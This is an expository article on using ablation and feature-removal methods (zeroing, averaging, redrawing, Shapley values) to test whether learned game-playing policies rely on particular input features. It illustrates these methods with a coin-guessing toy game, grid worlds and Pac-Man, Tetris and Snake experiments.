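# Testing by ablation whether a game feature matters to a learned policy

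## What it means for a feature to matter

A game-playing program built by machine learning chooses its moves with a *policy*, a function that maps what the player observes to a move. The policy is usually a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the moves are good. A *feature* is any fact about the game that the network receives, such as where the pieces stand, which moves came before, or which cards remain, or any fact that it computes from these. To find out which features the play depends on, researchers often use *ablation*, which means removing or disabling one part of the system and observing what changes. The results are easy to misread, largely because "does this feature matter?" can mean more than one thing.

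### The parts of a game-playing program

Most policies give a probability to every legal move, and the program either plays the most probable move or picks one at random according to those probabilities. Many strong programs also have a *value network*, which estimates who is winning, and a *search*, which tries out moves and replies and scores the positions they lead to. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), traces this method of looking ahead and scoring positions to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The chess program Deep Blue used it to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, combined search with trained networks. Search can correct a policy's bad suggestion, so a program with search may play well even if its policy plays poorly alone.

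The *observation* is what the player is allowed to see at a given moment. It includes the whole board in chess but leaves out the opponent's hand in many card games. The *encoding* turns the observation into numbers for the network. The usual encoding for board games is a stack of *input planes*, board-shaped grids that each record one fact about every square. One plane of a chess encoding might hold a 1 on each square with a white knight and a 0 everywhere else. A fact about the whole position, such as whose turn it is, can fill a plane with a single value.

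Policies learn mainly by imitation or by self-play. In imitation, the training procedure shows the network positions from recorded games and adjusts its output towards the move the expert chose. In self-play, the program plays against copies of itself, and the procedure makes the moves that led to wins more likely. Neither method specifies which features to use. The network learns to use its inputs in whatever way happened to reduce the error or raise the score, so its designers have to find out afterwards how it uses them.

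### Three questions in one

A feature has *game relevance* if the best possible play depends on it. Move history is relevant in Go because the rules forbid certain moves that recreate an earlier position, so two identical boards with different pasts can have different best moves. This is true regardless of how any Go program plays. A particular network's *reliance* on the history is whether it uses it, and two networks with equal results can differ in their reliance. A designer deciding which input planes to include also cares about *training value*, which is whether having the feature makes a policy learn faster or end up stronger.

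A feature can matter to a learned model without mattering to the task, and the clearest examples come from problems much smaller than Go. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) describes one in Monk1, an artificial classification task with three relevant features and three irrelevant ones. A standard program for learning decision trees (branching sequences of simple tests) produced a tree with 15 tests, five of them on irrelevant features, and an error rate of 24.3%. When the program received only the three relevant features, the error fell to 11.1%. Removing the irrelevant features from the first tree's inputs after training would surely have changed its answers, but that would not have shown that the task depends on them.

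A learner can also rely on a feature that predicts the answer imperfectly, even when it has other features that determine the answer. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, built a task in which four features together determine the answer and a fifth agrees with it 75% of the time. Tree learners put the fifth feature at the top of the tree because it looks the most informative on its own. Discarding features step by step and retraining reduced the error on this task from 18.8% to 0%.

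A feature can also matter to the game without the policy relying on it. Kohavi and John give an example with three yes-or-no features, where the answer is yes if X1 and X2 both hold or if X3 holds. All three affect the answer. But if a learner can only express rules of the form "all of these conditions hold", its best rule is X3 alone. That rule is right in seven of the eight possible cases, and adding X1 or X2 makes it less accurate.

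Training value should be separated from game relevance because a feature that perfect play doesn't need can still matter in training. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a small example. A player makes two moves, each either "solid" or "dashed". Opening with solid earns nothing and leads to a state where either move earns 3. Opening with dashed earns 1 and leads to a state where solid earns 0 and dashed earns 1. The two closing states differ only in a variable Y. Playing solid, then dashed, earns the maximum total of 3, and a player can do this without looking at Y.

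Suppose Y is hidden from a learner that uses Q-learning, a method that judges a move by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the state it leads to. Without Y, the two closing states look the same. Both opening moves then seem to lead to the same place, and dashed gives 1 more reward on the way, so the learner settles on dashed for a total of 2. The learner needed Y to find the better policy, even though following that policy does not require Y. How far this carries over to other learners is an open question. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman prove that Q-learning can go wrong in this way in general, but add that policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, may still work. A feature's training value always depends on the training method.

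A feature can also make a policy worse. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) took 12 simulated movement tasks, such as walking, hopping and swimming, and added 40 variables that affected neither the reward nor the movement. Half were random noise, and half were a fixed function of the learner's last action. With three widely used learning algorithms, and averaged over the tasks, policies trained on all the variables did consistently worse than policies that received only the useful ones. According to their analysis, more data would not fully solve this problem, because in a simple linear model the extra inputs slow learning even with unlimited data. These tasks are not games, but a game encoding could cause the same problem if it includes many facts that the best play can ignore.

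### Defining game relevance

Jong and Stone supply a definition that fits game play closely. Describe each state of the game by a set of variables, and split them into those to keep, X, and those under suspicion, Y. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward a player can expect after taking action a in state s and playing perfectly from then on. Then Y is *policy irrelevant* at s if there is a single action a such that

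Q(s′, a) ≥ Q(s′, a′)

for every alternative action a′ and every state s′ that agrees with s on X. In words: whatever value Y takes, a is among the best moves. If this holds at every state, Y is policy irrelevant for the whole game. Y may still change *which* moves are tied for best, so long as one move stays on the list throughout.

The definition assumes one decision-maker who sees the whole state. In chess, Q has to mean the result against the opponent's best replies. In a game with hidden cards, s has to stand for everything the player knows, including past observations.

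A feature can matter in some states of a game and not in others. In Jong and Stone's main test problem, which has 500 possible states, a taxi on a small grid has to collect a passenger at one landmark and drop them at another. While the passenger is waiting, the destination is irrelevant because the taxi has to drive to the passenger first. Once the passenger is aboard, the destination matters on all but four squares, where the layout makes "north" a best move for every destination. A researcher who sampled only the pick-up phase would conclude that the destination never matters.

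For a game small enough to solve, the definition can be checked mechanically. For other games, researchers have only noisy, learned estimates of Q. In one run on the two-move game, Jong and Stone's learner valued the two equally good closing moves at 3.00 and 2.60, which taken at face value would suggest that the player has to know Y. So they trained the learner 25 times from scratch and used a statistical test on each pair of moves to check whether the 25 pairs of estimates were compatible with move a being at least as good as move a′. They scored each move by its lowest p-value across all rival moves and all values of Y, and counted the feature as relevant if the highest-scoring move was still below 0.05. Y scored 0.731 and 0.367 in the two situations where they tested it, while X, which the player does need, scored 0.001 and 0.000. An alternative test, which builds a probabilistic model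 of the game from recorded play and solves many sampled versions of it, needs less play but more computation. As with ablation, a result of "irrelevant" from such a test means only that it found no difference.

Policy irrelevance preserves only the best move, but some purposes require preserving more. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) lists it among five ways to merge game states, which differ in what they preserve. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions.) The same three researchers' paper on transfer shows how this choice affects which features matter, using a grid world with two coordinates (X and Y), a colour and a counter. X is enough to preserve the best move, while preserving that move's value as well requires both X and Y. Preserving the value of every move, including the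 bad ones, also requires the colour, because it determines the value of a move that perfect play never uses. The counter is irrelevant by all three standards.

A game program's value network can therefore need a feature that is irrelevant to its policy. In the two-move game, the closing move can be the same in both closing states, but one state is worth 3 and the other 1, so the value network cannot estimate both correctly without Y.

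All these definitions are yes-or-no, which is sometimes too strict. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) lets a player treat states as identical when the Q values of every move differ by at most a small amount ε. The paper proves that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the player then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible total of 10. This bound is loose, but it allows for a feature that is relevant under a yes-or-no definition yet has almost no effect on the player's total reward.

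Kohavi and John approach relevance from prediction, where the task is to name the right answer from a list of features. Adapted to games, the answer is the right move m. Let f be the value of the feature in question and r the values of all the others. The feature is *strongly relevant* if, for some combination that can actually occur,

P(m | f, r) ≠ P(m | r),

that is, if knowing f changes the probability of m even for somebody who already knows everything else. It is *weakly relevant* if this fails, but the same inequality holds for some smaller selection of the other features in place of r. Such a feature adds something only when certain others are absent. A feature that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is *irrelevant*.

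A policy trained by imitation learns to predict the expert's move, which may not be the best one. The player's rating, for example, helps predict the move but has no bearing on which move is best.

Weak relevance is the difficult category, and Jong and Stone encounter the same difficulty with policy irrelevance. If a set of variables is policy irrelevant, so is every subset of it, but variables that are each policy irrelevant may not be irrelevant as a set. For example, if a variable that the player always needs is duplicated, each copy is policy irrelevant given the other, but the player still needs one of them.

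### The arrow, the lamp and the clock

The running example is a very small game with this structure. A coin lies on the left or on the right with equal chance, and the player wins by naming the side. The player sees an arrow that always points to the coin, a lamp that always shows the same side as the arrow, and a clock whose reading is independent of the coin's position. The encoding gives the arrow and the lamp each the value −1 for left and +1 for right.

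Policy S adds the two signals. It outputs "right" if the sum is positive, outputs "left" if it is negative, and picks at random if it is zero. Policy A reads only the arrow. Both win 100% of their games.

| Feature | Game relevance | Reliance | Training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Weak | S and A | None for final strength if the lamp is present |
| Lamp | Weak | S only | None for final strength if the arrow is present |
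| Clock | None | Neither | None for final strength; may slow learning |

The entries for game relevance follow from the definitions. Once the player knows that the lamp shows right, the coin is on the right with probability 1. The arrow cannot raise that probability, so it is not strongly relevant. Without the lamp, the arrow raises the probability from 1/2 to 1, so it is weakly relevant. By the same argument, the lamp is weakly but not strongly relevant. The clock is irrelevant because it does not change the probability, whatever else the player knows.

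Training value is harder to determine because it depends on the learner as well as the game. A learner with either signal can reach 100%, and one with neither can do no better than 50%, but the speed of learning varies between learners. A simple network that adds up its inputs may learn faster with both signals than with one, because each correction adjusts two agreeing inputs and so changes the output more.

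Only the lamp's reliance entry differs between the two policies. S and A give the same answer to every observation the game can produce, so we cannot tell them apart from any number of ordinary games. In S the sum is always +2 or −2, so the rule for ties never applies.

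## Removing a feature from a trained policy

To tell Policies S and A apart by their outputs, we have to give them an observation that the coin game cannot produce. Most *play-time ablations* also use such observations. A play-time ablation removes a feature from the input of a trained policy without training the policy further. The test takes little compute, but the same feature can appear essential or irrelevant depending on what replaces it.

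### The procedure

A typical network expects a fixed number of inputs and cannot run with some of them missing, so removing a feature means overwriting it. This takes four steps:

1. Choose the feature and find every input that carries it. If a chess encoding has planes for the last few positions as well as the current one, overwriting only the current knight plane leaves near-copies of it in place.
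2. Choose a *replacement value*, or a rule that generates one at each turn.
3. Run the unchanged network on the altered input while the game and the opponent carry on as normal. If the program uses search, decide whether the network loses the feature at every position the search examines, and whether the value network loses it too.
4. Compare the results with those of the same policy on intact inputs, over many games against the same opponents.

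As a formula, let f be the feature's value, r everything else the network receives, and π(m | f, r) the probability that the policy plays move m. The replacement rule q(f̃ | r) is the probability that the network receives f̃ in place of f. The ablated policy is then

π̃(m | r) = Σ q(f̃ | r) π(m | f̃, r),

where the sum runs over all possible replacement values, and the effect of the feature is

Δ = E[G | π] − E[G | π̃].

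G is the result of a game, for example 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and E is the average over many games. A Δ of 0.25 means the policy scores, on average, a quarter of a point less per game without the feature, and a negative Δ means it scores more without it. Once the researcher has picked the policy, the feature and the opponents, q is the only choice left in the formula.

Δ compares whole games. An ablated policy makes different moves, reaches positions that the intact policy would have avoided, and must play those without the feature too. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines a narrower effect, in which the policy loses the feature in one chosen state and keeps full information everywhere else. Any change in the expected reward therefore comes from how the policy acts in that state.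 This measure is better for explaining a single decision, while Δ is better for measuring how much the policy depends on the feature over a game.

### Zero, the average and "unknown"

The simplest way to remove a feature is to replace its input values with zeros, but in many game encodings a zero carries information. In chess, a white-knight plane full of zeros means that White has no knights, and a zero in the castling input means that the player may no longer castle. A zero on the side-to-move plane may mean that it is Black's turn.

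Zeroing such an input gives the network false information rather than removing information. If the play changes, the policy does respond to the feature, but the size of the change reflects how the policy responds to false information. Zeroing also has no effect where the value is already zero. In an endgame where neither side can castle, zeroing the castling inputs leaves the observation unchanged, so a test on such endgames will give a Δ of 0 for any policy.

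A blank input can be just as informative. Beechey and colleagues analysed a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the player has three guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. The inputs for guesses not yet made hold a special "empty" value. The analysis gave much of the credit for the policy's first guess to the empty row where that guess would go, because that row being empty identifies the start of the game. Blanking the row later in the game to "remove" it would make the board describe a different stage of play.

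Replacing the feature with its average over many positions avoids picking one extreme, but the average of several legitimate values is often not legitimate itself. If the side to move is encoded as 0 or 1, its average is about 0.5, which represents neither player. Real knight planes contain only zeros and ones, but their average contains fractions. The method assumes that an input halfway between two values produces an output halfway between their outputs, which need not be true of a network with many layers. The formula for π̃ instead averages the network's *output* over several replacement values.

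A third option is to reserve a special value for "unknown". Beechey and colleagues point out that this does not work on a finished policy, because the policy was never trained to treat that value as missing information. Designers can fix this by hiding the feature at random during training, so that the network learns to do without it. But this produces a different policy, which may rely on the feature to a different degree than one trained without hiding it.

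### Redrawing the value

The researcher can also replace the feature's value with one copied from another position instead of a constant. In *independent redrawing*, the researcher picks that position at random, so the replacement values occur with their usual frequency. The combination with the other features may still be impossible. For example, if a chess position has the white king on g1, White has lost the right to castle, but a value copied from an opening position may restore it. If the researcher redraws the value every turn, the castling right may also vanish and return several times in a game.

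*Fitted redrawing* avoids this by copying the value only from positions that match the current one on all the other features. In the formula, q(f̃ | r) becomes the probability of f̃ given r, so the network receives only inputs that could occur. In practice, two chess middlegames almost never match on all features but one, so the researcher usually needs a second model to predict plausible values for the removed feature, and that model's errors affect the result.

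Beechey and colleagues apply this method to a policy by averaging its move probabilities over all states that have the same values for the remaining features, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. They prove that, of all policies that see only the remaining features, this average is closest to the original, as measured by the mean squared difference in move probabilities. It is therefore a natural guess at how the policy would act without the feature.

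Even when the researcher can calculate the fitted values exactly, the ablation removes nothing if the other features determine the missing one, because the redraw always returns the original value. In Beechey and colleagues' example, a vehicle meets two road signs, one pointing right at 10 miles from the destination and one pointing left at 2 miles. Each distance goes with one direction, so fitted redrawing restores whichever feature is hidden, and the method cannot show which of the two the vehicle's policy uses.

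### Results in the coin game

In the coin game we can work out every one of these results exactly. Start by removing the arrow.

- With zero as the replacement, Policy S adds 0 to the lamp's value. The sum is +1 or −1, always on the coin's side, and S wins 100% of its games. Policy A receives the same zero in every game, so its answer cannot depend on where the coin is, and it wins 50%.
- The average gives the same results, because the arrow is −1 half the time and +1 half the time and so averages 0.
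- With independent redrawing, the arrow points at random. In half the games it happens to agree with the lamp and S wins. In the other half the two signals cancel, the sum is 0, and S guesses and wins half of those games. Its total is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. A follows a random arrow and wins 50%.
- With fitted redrawing, the new arrow value comes from games in which the lamp showed the same side. The arrow always agreed with the lamp in those games, so nothing changes and both policies win 100%.

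| Feature removed | Replacement | S wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Zero or average | 100% | 50% |
| Arrow | Independent redraw | 75% | 50% |
| Arrow | Fitted redraw | 100% | 100% |
| Lamp | Zero or average | 100% | 100% |
| Lamp | Independent redraw | 75% | 100% |
| Lamp | Fitted redraw | 100% | 100% |

Fitted redrawing makes the arrow appear irrelevant to Policy A, although the arrow is the only signal A uses. Zeroing gives the correct result for A but wrongly suggests that S uses neither signal. Only independent redrawing gives the correct yes-or-no answer about reliance in all four cases.

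The 75% score is less trustworthy than it looks because it comes entirely from S's rule for ties, which never applies in a real game. Redrawing the arrow would leave the score at 100% if S followed the lamp whenever the sum was zero, and lower it to 50% if S followed the arrow. All three versions of S play every possible game identically, but the ablation gives them different scores.

The version that follows the arrow on ties gives the same answer as Policy A to all four combinations of −1 and +1, including the two impossible ones. But when the researcher zeroes the arrow, this version follows the lamp and wins 100% of the time, while A wins 50%. The difference comes only from how the two policies respond to 0, a value that neither the arrow nor the lamp ever takes in the game.

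The win rate also depends on how the researcher combines the redraws. It is 75% if S receives one random arrow value per game. If the researcher instead averages S's output over both arrow values, the average gives the coin's side a probability of 75%. Sampling a move from that average also wins 75% of games, but always playing the more probable move wins 100%.

### The dispute over impossible inputs

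The zeroed arrow and the conflicting signals are both *off-distribution inputs*, a kind that did not occur in training, so nothing in training ensures that the network behaves sensibly on them. Statisticians have argued for years about whether a test should use such inputs at all, mostly for models that predict an outcome from a table of data. For these models, independent redrawing is usually done by *permutation*, in which the tester shuffles one column of the table, runs the model again, and takes the increase in its error as the column's importance.

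*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) argues against shuffling a feature, because when two features normally go together, shuffling one forces the model to answer in regions where it had little or no data. The first version of the paper, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

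Hooker and Mentch's main experiment used simulated data with ten features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features all had a weight of 1. When all the features were independent, permutation ranked them correctly. When the first two were strongly correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0.9, permutation ranked those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. This happened with random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks. It did not happen with simple linear models, because they extend in a straight line beyond their data and the true relationship was a straight line.

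In a smaller experiment, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data where the outcome depended on only one feature and a second feature was merely correlated with the first. The networks' predictions varied much more in regions without data than in regions with it. A permutation score takes much of its value from the regions without data, so it partly measures how one particular network happened to turn out. S's tie rule causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

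Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent redrawing. They distinguish the properties of a real object from the numbers fed into an algorithm. A man cannot be pregnant, but anyone can enter that combination into a model and see how it responds. On this view, an ablation is an intervention that changes one input and leaves the others alone, so the new value should not depend on theirs.

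One example from Janzing and colleagues is almost exactly Policy A. Two yes-or-no features always agree, and the function returns the first and ignores the second. They scored the features with Shapley values, a method of dividing credit that also considers cases in which both features are missing. The ignored feature received a credit of +¼ or −¼, depending on its value, under fitted redrawing, and zero under independent redrawing. The creators of SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, had proposed the fitted version in principle but used the independent one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right method.

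This disagreement is partly about what the test should measure. Hooker and Mentch check their scores against the formula that generated the data, which in a game would correspond to game relevance. Janzing and colleagues check theirs against the function the model computes, which is reliance. If a forest gives weight to a useless feature in a region with no data, the feature's score is wrong by the first standard and correct by the second. For a study of reliance, Janzing and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about whether a policy reads an input, but Hooker and Mentch's objection still applies to the size of the effect, which depends on the policy's outputs for inputs that would never occur in play.

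Beechey and colleagues consider both methods for policies and mainly use the fitted one. They reason that a change in a policy's behaviour has no clear meaning if the altered input doesn't correspond to any state of the game. They also doubt that it matters much in practice whether a feature the policy ignores scores exactly zero, because trained networks tend to use every input at least a little. That seems right for large networks, but fitted redrawing can still give a score of zero to a feature the policy depends on completely, as it does with Policy A.

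*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing explanation methods, including permutation tests and SHAP, by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. This framework also helps in comparing game studies. Two ablations of the same input plane can give different results simply because one researcher set the plane to zero and the other resampled its values.

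### Newer replacements

Recent work on replacement values has mostly tried to make fitted redrawing practical. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing method that predicts a feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the examples, and adds them back. In a test with two features at a correlation of 0.95, this method still produced some values outside the possible range. The paper's version converts each feature to its position on a bell curve, shuffles the errors on that scale, and converts the result back. In the test, the new points stayed within the region covered by the real data.

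The new data provably follow the same distribution as the old if the features depend on each other the way variables on a joint bell curve do (a "Gaussian copula"). Board games such as chess badly violate this assumption, because squares are either occupied or empty, each side has exactly one king, and the rules forbid some combinations. Another method changes a value only within a narrow interval around it, which keeps the altered point close to real data. This doesn't work for a castling right, which has no nearby value.

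Their analysis of the two kinds of redrawing applies better here. If a model predicts perfectly and error is measured as squared error, the score under independent redrawing is twice a quantity that is zero only if the model ignores the feature. Under fitted redrawing, the score is twice the variation in the output that remains once all the other features are known. For Policy A's arrow, the score is positive under independent redrawing and zero under fitted redrawing. The two methods measure different things, so it is useful to run both. An effect under accurate fitted redrawing shows that the policy uses something in the feature that the other inputs do not supply. If only independent redrawing has an effect, the policy may be using information that other features also supply, or it may be reacting to impossible inputs.

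### Editing the game itself

A researcher can also change the game and let the encoding produce the new inputs. To remove White's castling right in chess, one can set up the same position with a history in which the king moved and came back. The history planes, the castling input and the list of legal moves are then consistent. In video games, one can likewise alter an object on the screen or in the game's memory, for example by hiding the opponent in Pong.

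Edits like these can give the network consistent inputs, but they may also change the task. If castling was White's best move, even a perfect player will do worse without the right to castle, so the whole drop in results can't be attributed to the policy's reliance on the feature. An edit may also change more than the intended feature. Deleting a knight changes the material balance, the attacked squares and the available moves. In the coin game, moving the coin to the other side changes both the arrow and the lamp. Both policies change their answer and still win 100% of the time, so the edit confirms that they track the coin but not which signal they use.

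### Zeroed inputs in Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake

*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard a simple zeroing experiment can be to interpret. Its programs play versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that do not wait for the player. A trained planner chooses moves by searching through possible continuations while the game continues. A second, smaller network, called the gate, decides how many frames the planner gets for its search, from one to four. During the search, the planner's own network supplies quick moves without searching.

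Muppidi and colleagues zeroed inputs only to the gate, the network that chooses how long to plan, not which moves to play. The planner kept its full view of the game. The gate normally receives the game observation, the elapsed time, intermediate features from the planner's network, and the planner's estimate of how well the game is going. The average returns (total reward per game) were as follows.

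| Game | Nothing zeroed | Observation zeroed | Time zeroed | Planner's features zeroed | Planner's estimate zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2245.6 | 2379.2 | 1571.2 | 1812.6 | 2189.8 |
| Tetris | 44.0 | 34.4 | 37.6 | 33.2 | 44.0 |
| Snake | 15.18 | 14.92 | 15.94 | 15.66 | 16.14 |

In Tetris, zeroing the observation reduced the return by 22%, and zeroing the planner's features reduced it by 25%. In Pac-Man, zeroing the gate's observation raised the return by 6%. The planner still saw the maze in every game, so this result does not show that a program can play Pac-Man without seeing it. The gate also still received information about the board through the planner's features, which come from the same observation, so the result does not show that the observation is useless for deciding how long to think.

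The rise may also be chance. The table has no error bars, and the Pac-Man gate with all its inputs scored 2370 in the study's main results but 2245.6 here. That gap of about 124 points is nearly as large as the 134-point gain from zeroing. The intact Snake gate's score also varied, from 16.54 in the main results to 15.18 in this table, and all four ablated scores fall within or just below that range. Muppidi and colleagues describe losing the planner's features as consistently disruptive, but the return in Snake rose slightly without them.

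If the gain in Pac-Man is real, the most likely explanation is that the gate had learned to use the observation badly, and replacing the observation with a constant zero happened to lead to better thinking times. The gain would then be specific to this gate and this replacement value. A gate trained from the start without the observation might do better or worse, and using a redrawn observation instead of zero might give a different result.

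The largest effect in the table has a similar ambiguity. Zeroing the time input cut the Pac-Man gate's return by 30% to 1571.2, well below the 2149 that the planner scored in the main results with a fixed three frames for every decision. The gate normally switches to shorter searches late in a game. If zero means the start of the game, as it would in a plain count of elapsed steps, then the gate received the opening time throughout the game, and part of the 30% drop may come from that wrong input rather than from the lack of time information.

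## Measuring what changes: moves, evaluations and results

The figures for Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake are average returns, which show how much reward the programs collected but not which decisions changed. A researcher can also compare the moves, or the program's estimates of how well it is doing. Beechey and colleagues call these three targets *outcome*, *behaviour* and *prediction*. Removing a feature can have a large effect on one and none on the others.

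### A formula for each

The simplest score for behaviour is the share of positions in which the chosen move changes. Take N positions, s₁ to s_N. Let m*(s) be the intact policy's most probable move in position s, and m̃*(s) the ablated policy's. Then

C = (1/N) Σ 1[m*(sᵢ) ≠ m̃*(sᵢ)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two moves differ and as 0 if they agree.

This score ignores how close the decision was. Suppose a policy gives two moves 51% and 49%, and the ablation swaps these figures. The chosen move changes, though the policy has hardly changed at all. If the probabilities go from 95% and 5% to 55% and 45%, the chosen move stays the same, but the policy now plays the other move far more often if it picks its moves at random. A *divergence* compares all the probabilities at once. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

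KL(s) = Σ π(m | s) ln[π(m | s) / π̃(m | s)],

where the sum runs over the legal moves and π̃ is the ablated policy. It is 0 if the two policies agree exactly, 0.0008 for the swap and 0.41 for the second example. It becomes infinite if the ablated policy never plays a move that the intact one sometimes plays. Half the sum of the absolute differences in probability avoids that problem, and gives 0.02 and 0.40.

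For prediction, let v̂(s) be the program's estimate of the result from position s, and ṽ(s) its estimate without the feature. The average change is

B = (1/N) Σ |v̂(sᵢ) − ṽ(sᵢ)|.

Without the absolute value, estimates that rise in some positions and fall in others could cancel out.

The score for outcome is Δ, the difference in average game result between the intact and the ablated policy. For two-player games, researchers often convert results into Elo points. If a player scores W per game against some opponent, with a draw as half a point, the rating difference between them is

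R = 400 log₁₀[W / (1 − W)],

which is the same as W = 1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400)). An even score gives 0 points, 64% gives about 100 and 75% gives about 191. To find the cost of an ablation in Elo, compute R for both versions against the same opponent and subtract. A fall from 75% to 50% costs 191 points and a fall from 95% to 70% costs 364, although Δ is 0.25 both times. R is infinite for a player that wins every game, so the plain win rate is easier to work with near the extremes.

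Elo also represents strength as a single number. If an ablation weakens a policy's defence against one kind of attack, the policy may win almost as often as before against most opponents but lose nearly every game to an opponent that uses that attack.

### Where the scores disagree

Removing a feature can change a policy's moves without lowering its return. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that follows road signs, with a reward of −1 for each turn it makes and 10 for arriving. At the first junction, both roads lead to the destination and are equally long, so the return is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns. At the second, the correct turn gives a return of 9, while the wrong one takes the vehicle off the map and gives −1. Suppose a policy follows the arrow on the sign and turns at random when the arrow is hidden. Hiding the arrow at either junction changes half of the policy's turns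 there. This doesn't affect the return at the first junction, but lowers it by 5 on average at the second.

The opposite case is common in games like chess, where a single bad move can lose the game. If an ablation changes 1% of a policy's moves, independently, then about 45% of games in which it makes 60 moves will contain at least one changed move. Whether these changes weaken the policy depends on which moves are changed, so a C of 0.01 can occur with no loss of strength or a very large one.

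Counting how often the policy finds the best move doesn't solve this, because some errors are worse than others. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a position in a grid world, a small board on which the player walks from square to square. Knowing the x-coordinate there does more than knowing the y-coordinate to make the best move likely, but it also makes the worst move more likely, so the two coordinates contribute equally to the return.

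A feature's credit for the predicted result can even have the opposite sign to its credit for the policy's move and for the actual result. In the small Mastermind game, one clue gives the number of letters in the right place. After a first guess of AA, a clue of 1 leaves two possible codes, AB and BA. The clue gets large positive credit for the policy's next guess and for the actual result because it narrows down the code. It gets large negative credit for the predicted result because a clue of 0 would have left only one possible code, and so a better expected result.

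### A feature that changes the estimate but not the play

Several studies before 2023 explained game-playing and control programs by using Shapley values to divide the value function's output among the features. The 2023 paper gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand. A player stands on a two-by-two grid, with the goal north of the upper row. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +10, so the best possible return is 9 from the upper row and 8 from the lower. The value function therefore depends on the row, but the policy needs neither coordinate because the best move is north on every square.

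Now suppose the player is in the lower row, and ask what the row contributes to the estimated return.

- With both coordinates hidden, the estimate is the average over all four squares, (8 + 8 + 9 + 9)/4 = 8.5. Revealing the row lowers it to 8.
- With the column known and the row hidden, the estimate is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. Revealing the row again lowers it to 8.

Either way the row receives a credit of −0.5. But the player walks north from that square and earns 8 whether or not it is given its row. The row's credit for the outcome should be 0, and it is 0 if we work out what the player would do without the feature and what that would earn.

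Noughts and crosses shows the reverse error. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so its value function is 0 in every position and no square gets any credit for the prediction. In the position Beechey and colleagues analyse, the opponent threatens to complete a line and the player must block at the bottom centre. Hiding the opponent's two marks from the player could easily lose it the game, and the analysis of outcomes gives those two squares the most credit.

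Both errors arise because the value function estimates what the intact policy will earn. When a feature is hidden only from the value function, the policy still sees it, so its moves don't change. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that they picked unusual examples, one with the same best move everywhere and one with the same value everywhere. But the credits for prediction and for performance also differed persistently in a randomly built grid world with 80 states.

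A study that blanks an input plane and reports only the shift in the value network's output measures the feature's effect on the network's predictions. If the program chooses moves by comparing their estimated values, the shift affects play only when it changes the order of the moves. Lowering every move's estimate by the same amount, for example, does not change the choice.

### Fixed positions and whole games

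Researchers usually measure behaviour and prediction on a fixed set of positions, often from the intact policy's own games. The intact and ablated policies receive the same positions, so differences between positions can't affect the comparison, and no new games are needed. Measuring outcome usually requires whole games, in which the two policies soon reach different positions.

A fixed set of positions can miss most of the damage. In chess, a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. A policy that is winning but receives no move history could move its pieces back and forth until its opponent can claim such a draw. If the set comes from the games of an intact policy that avoids repetitions, it will contain few positions in which the history would have changed the move, and C will be close to 0. Whole games would show the lost half-points. Adding positions from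 the ablated policy's own games to the set would also help, because those are the positions in which it has to choose moves without the feature.

Measuring over whole games also has a weakness, because Δ adds up everything that went wrong without showing where. The local effect that Beechey and colleagues measure, one state at a time, avoids this. Their global version removes features in every state and averages the effect over the states the policy normally visits. In another of their grid worlds, the best move is east from one starting square and north from everywhere else. The global credit is 1.43 for the x-coordinate and 0.64 for the y-coordinate, so both appear useful. But the local effect of y is *negative* in the starting square where north is best. A policy given only the y-coordinate can't distinguish the two starting squares, so it goes east from there more often than a policy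 given neither coordinate.

### What search can hide

Because search can correct a policy's bad suggestions, it can also hide the effect of an ablation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, shogi and Go, shows how this works. Its search tries out moves many times over, and each time picks the move with the highest

Q(m) + c · P(m) · √T / (1 + n(m)).

Q(m) is the average result so far from trying move m, P(m) is the probability the policy network gives it, n(m) is the number of times it has been tried, T is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. The policy network therefore mainly affects which moves the search tries first. As n(m) grows, the search's choice comes to depend mostly on the measured results, Q(m).

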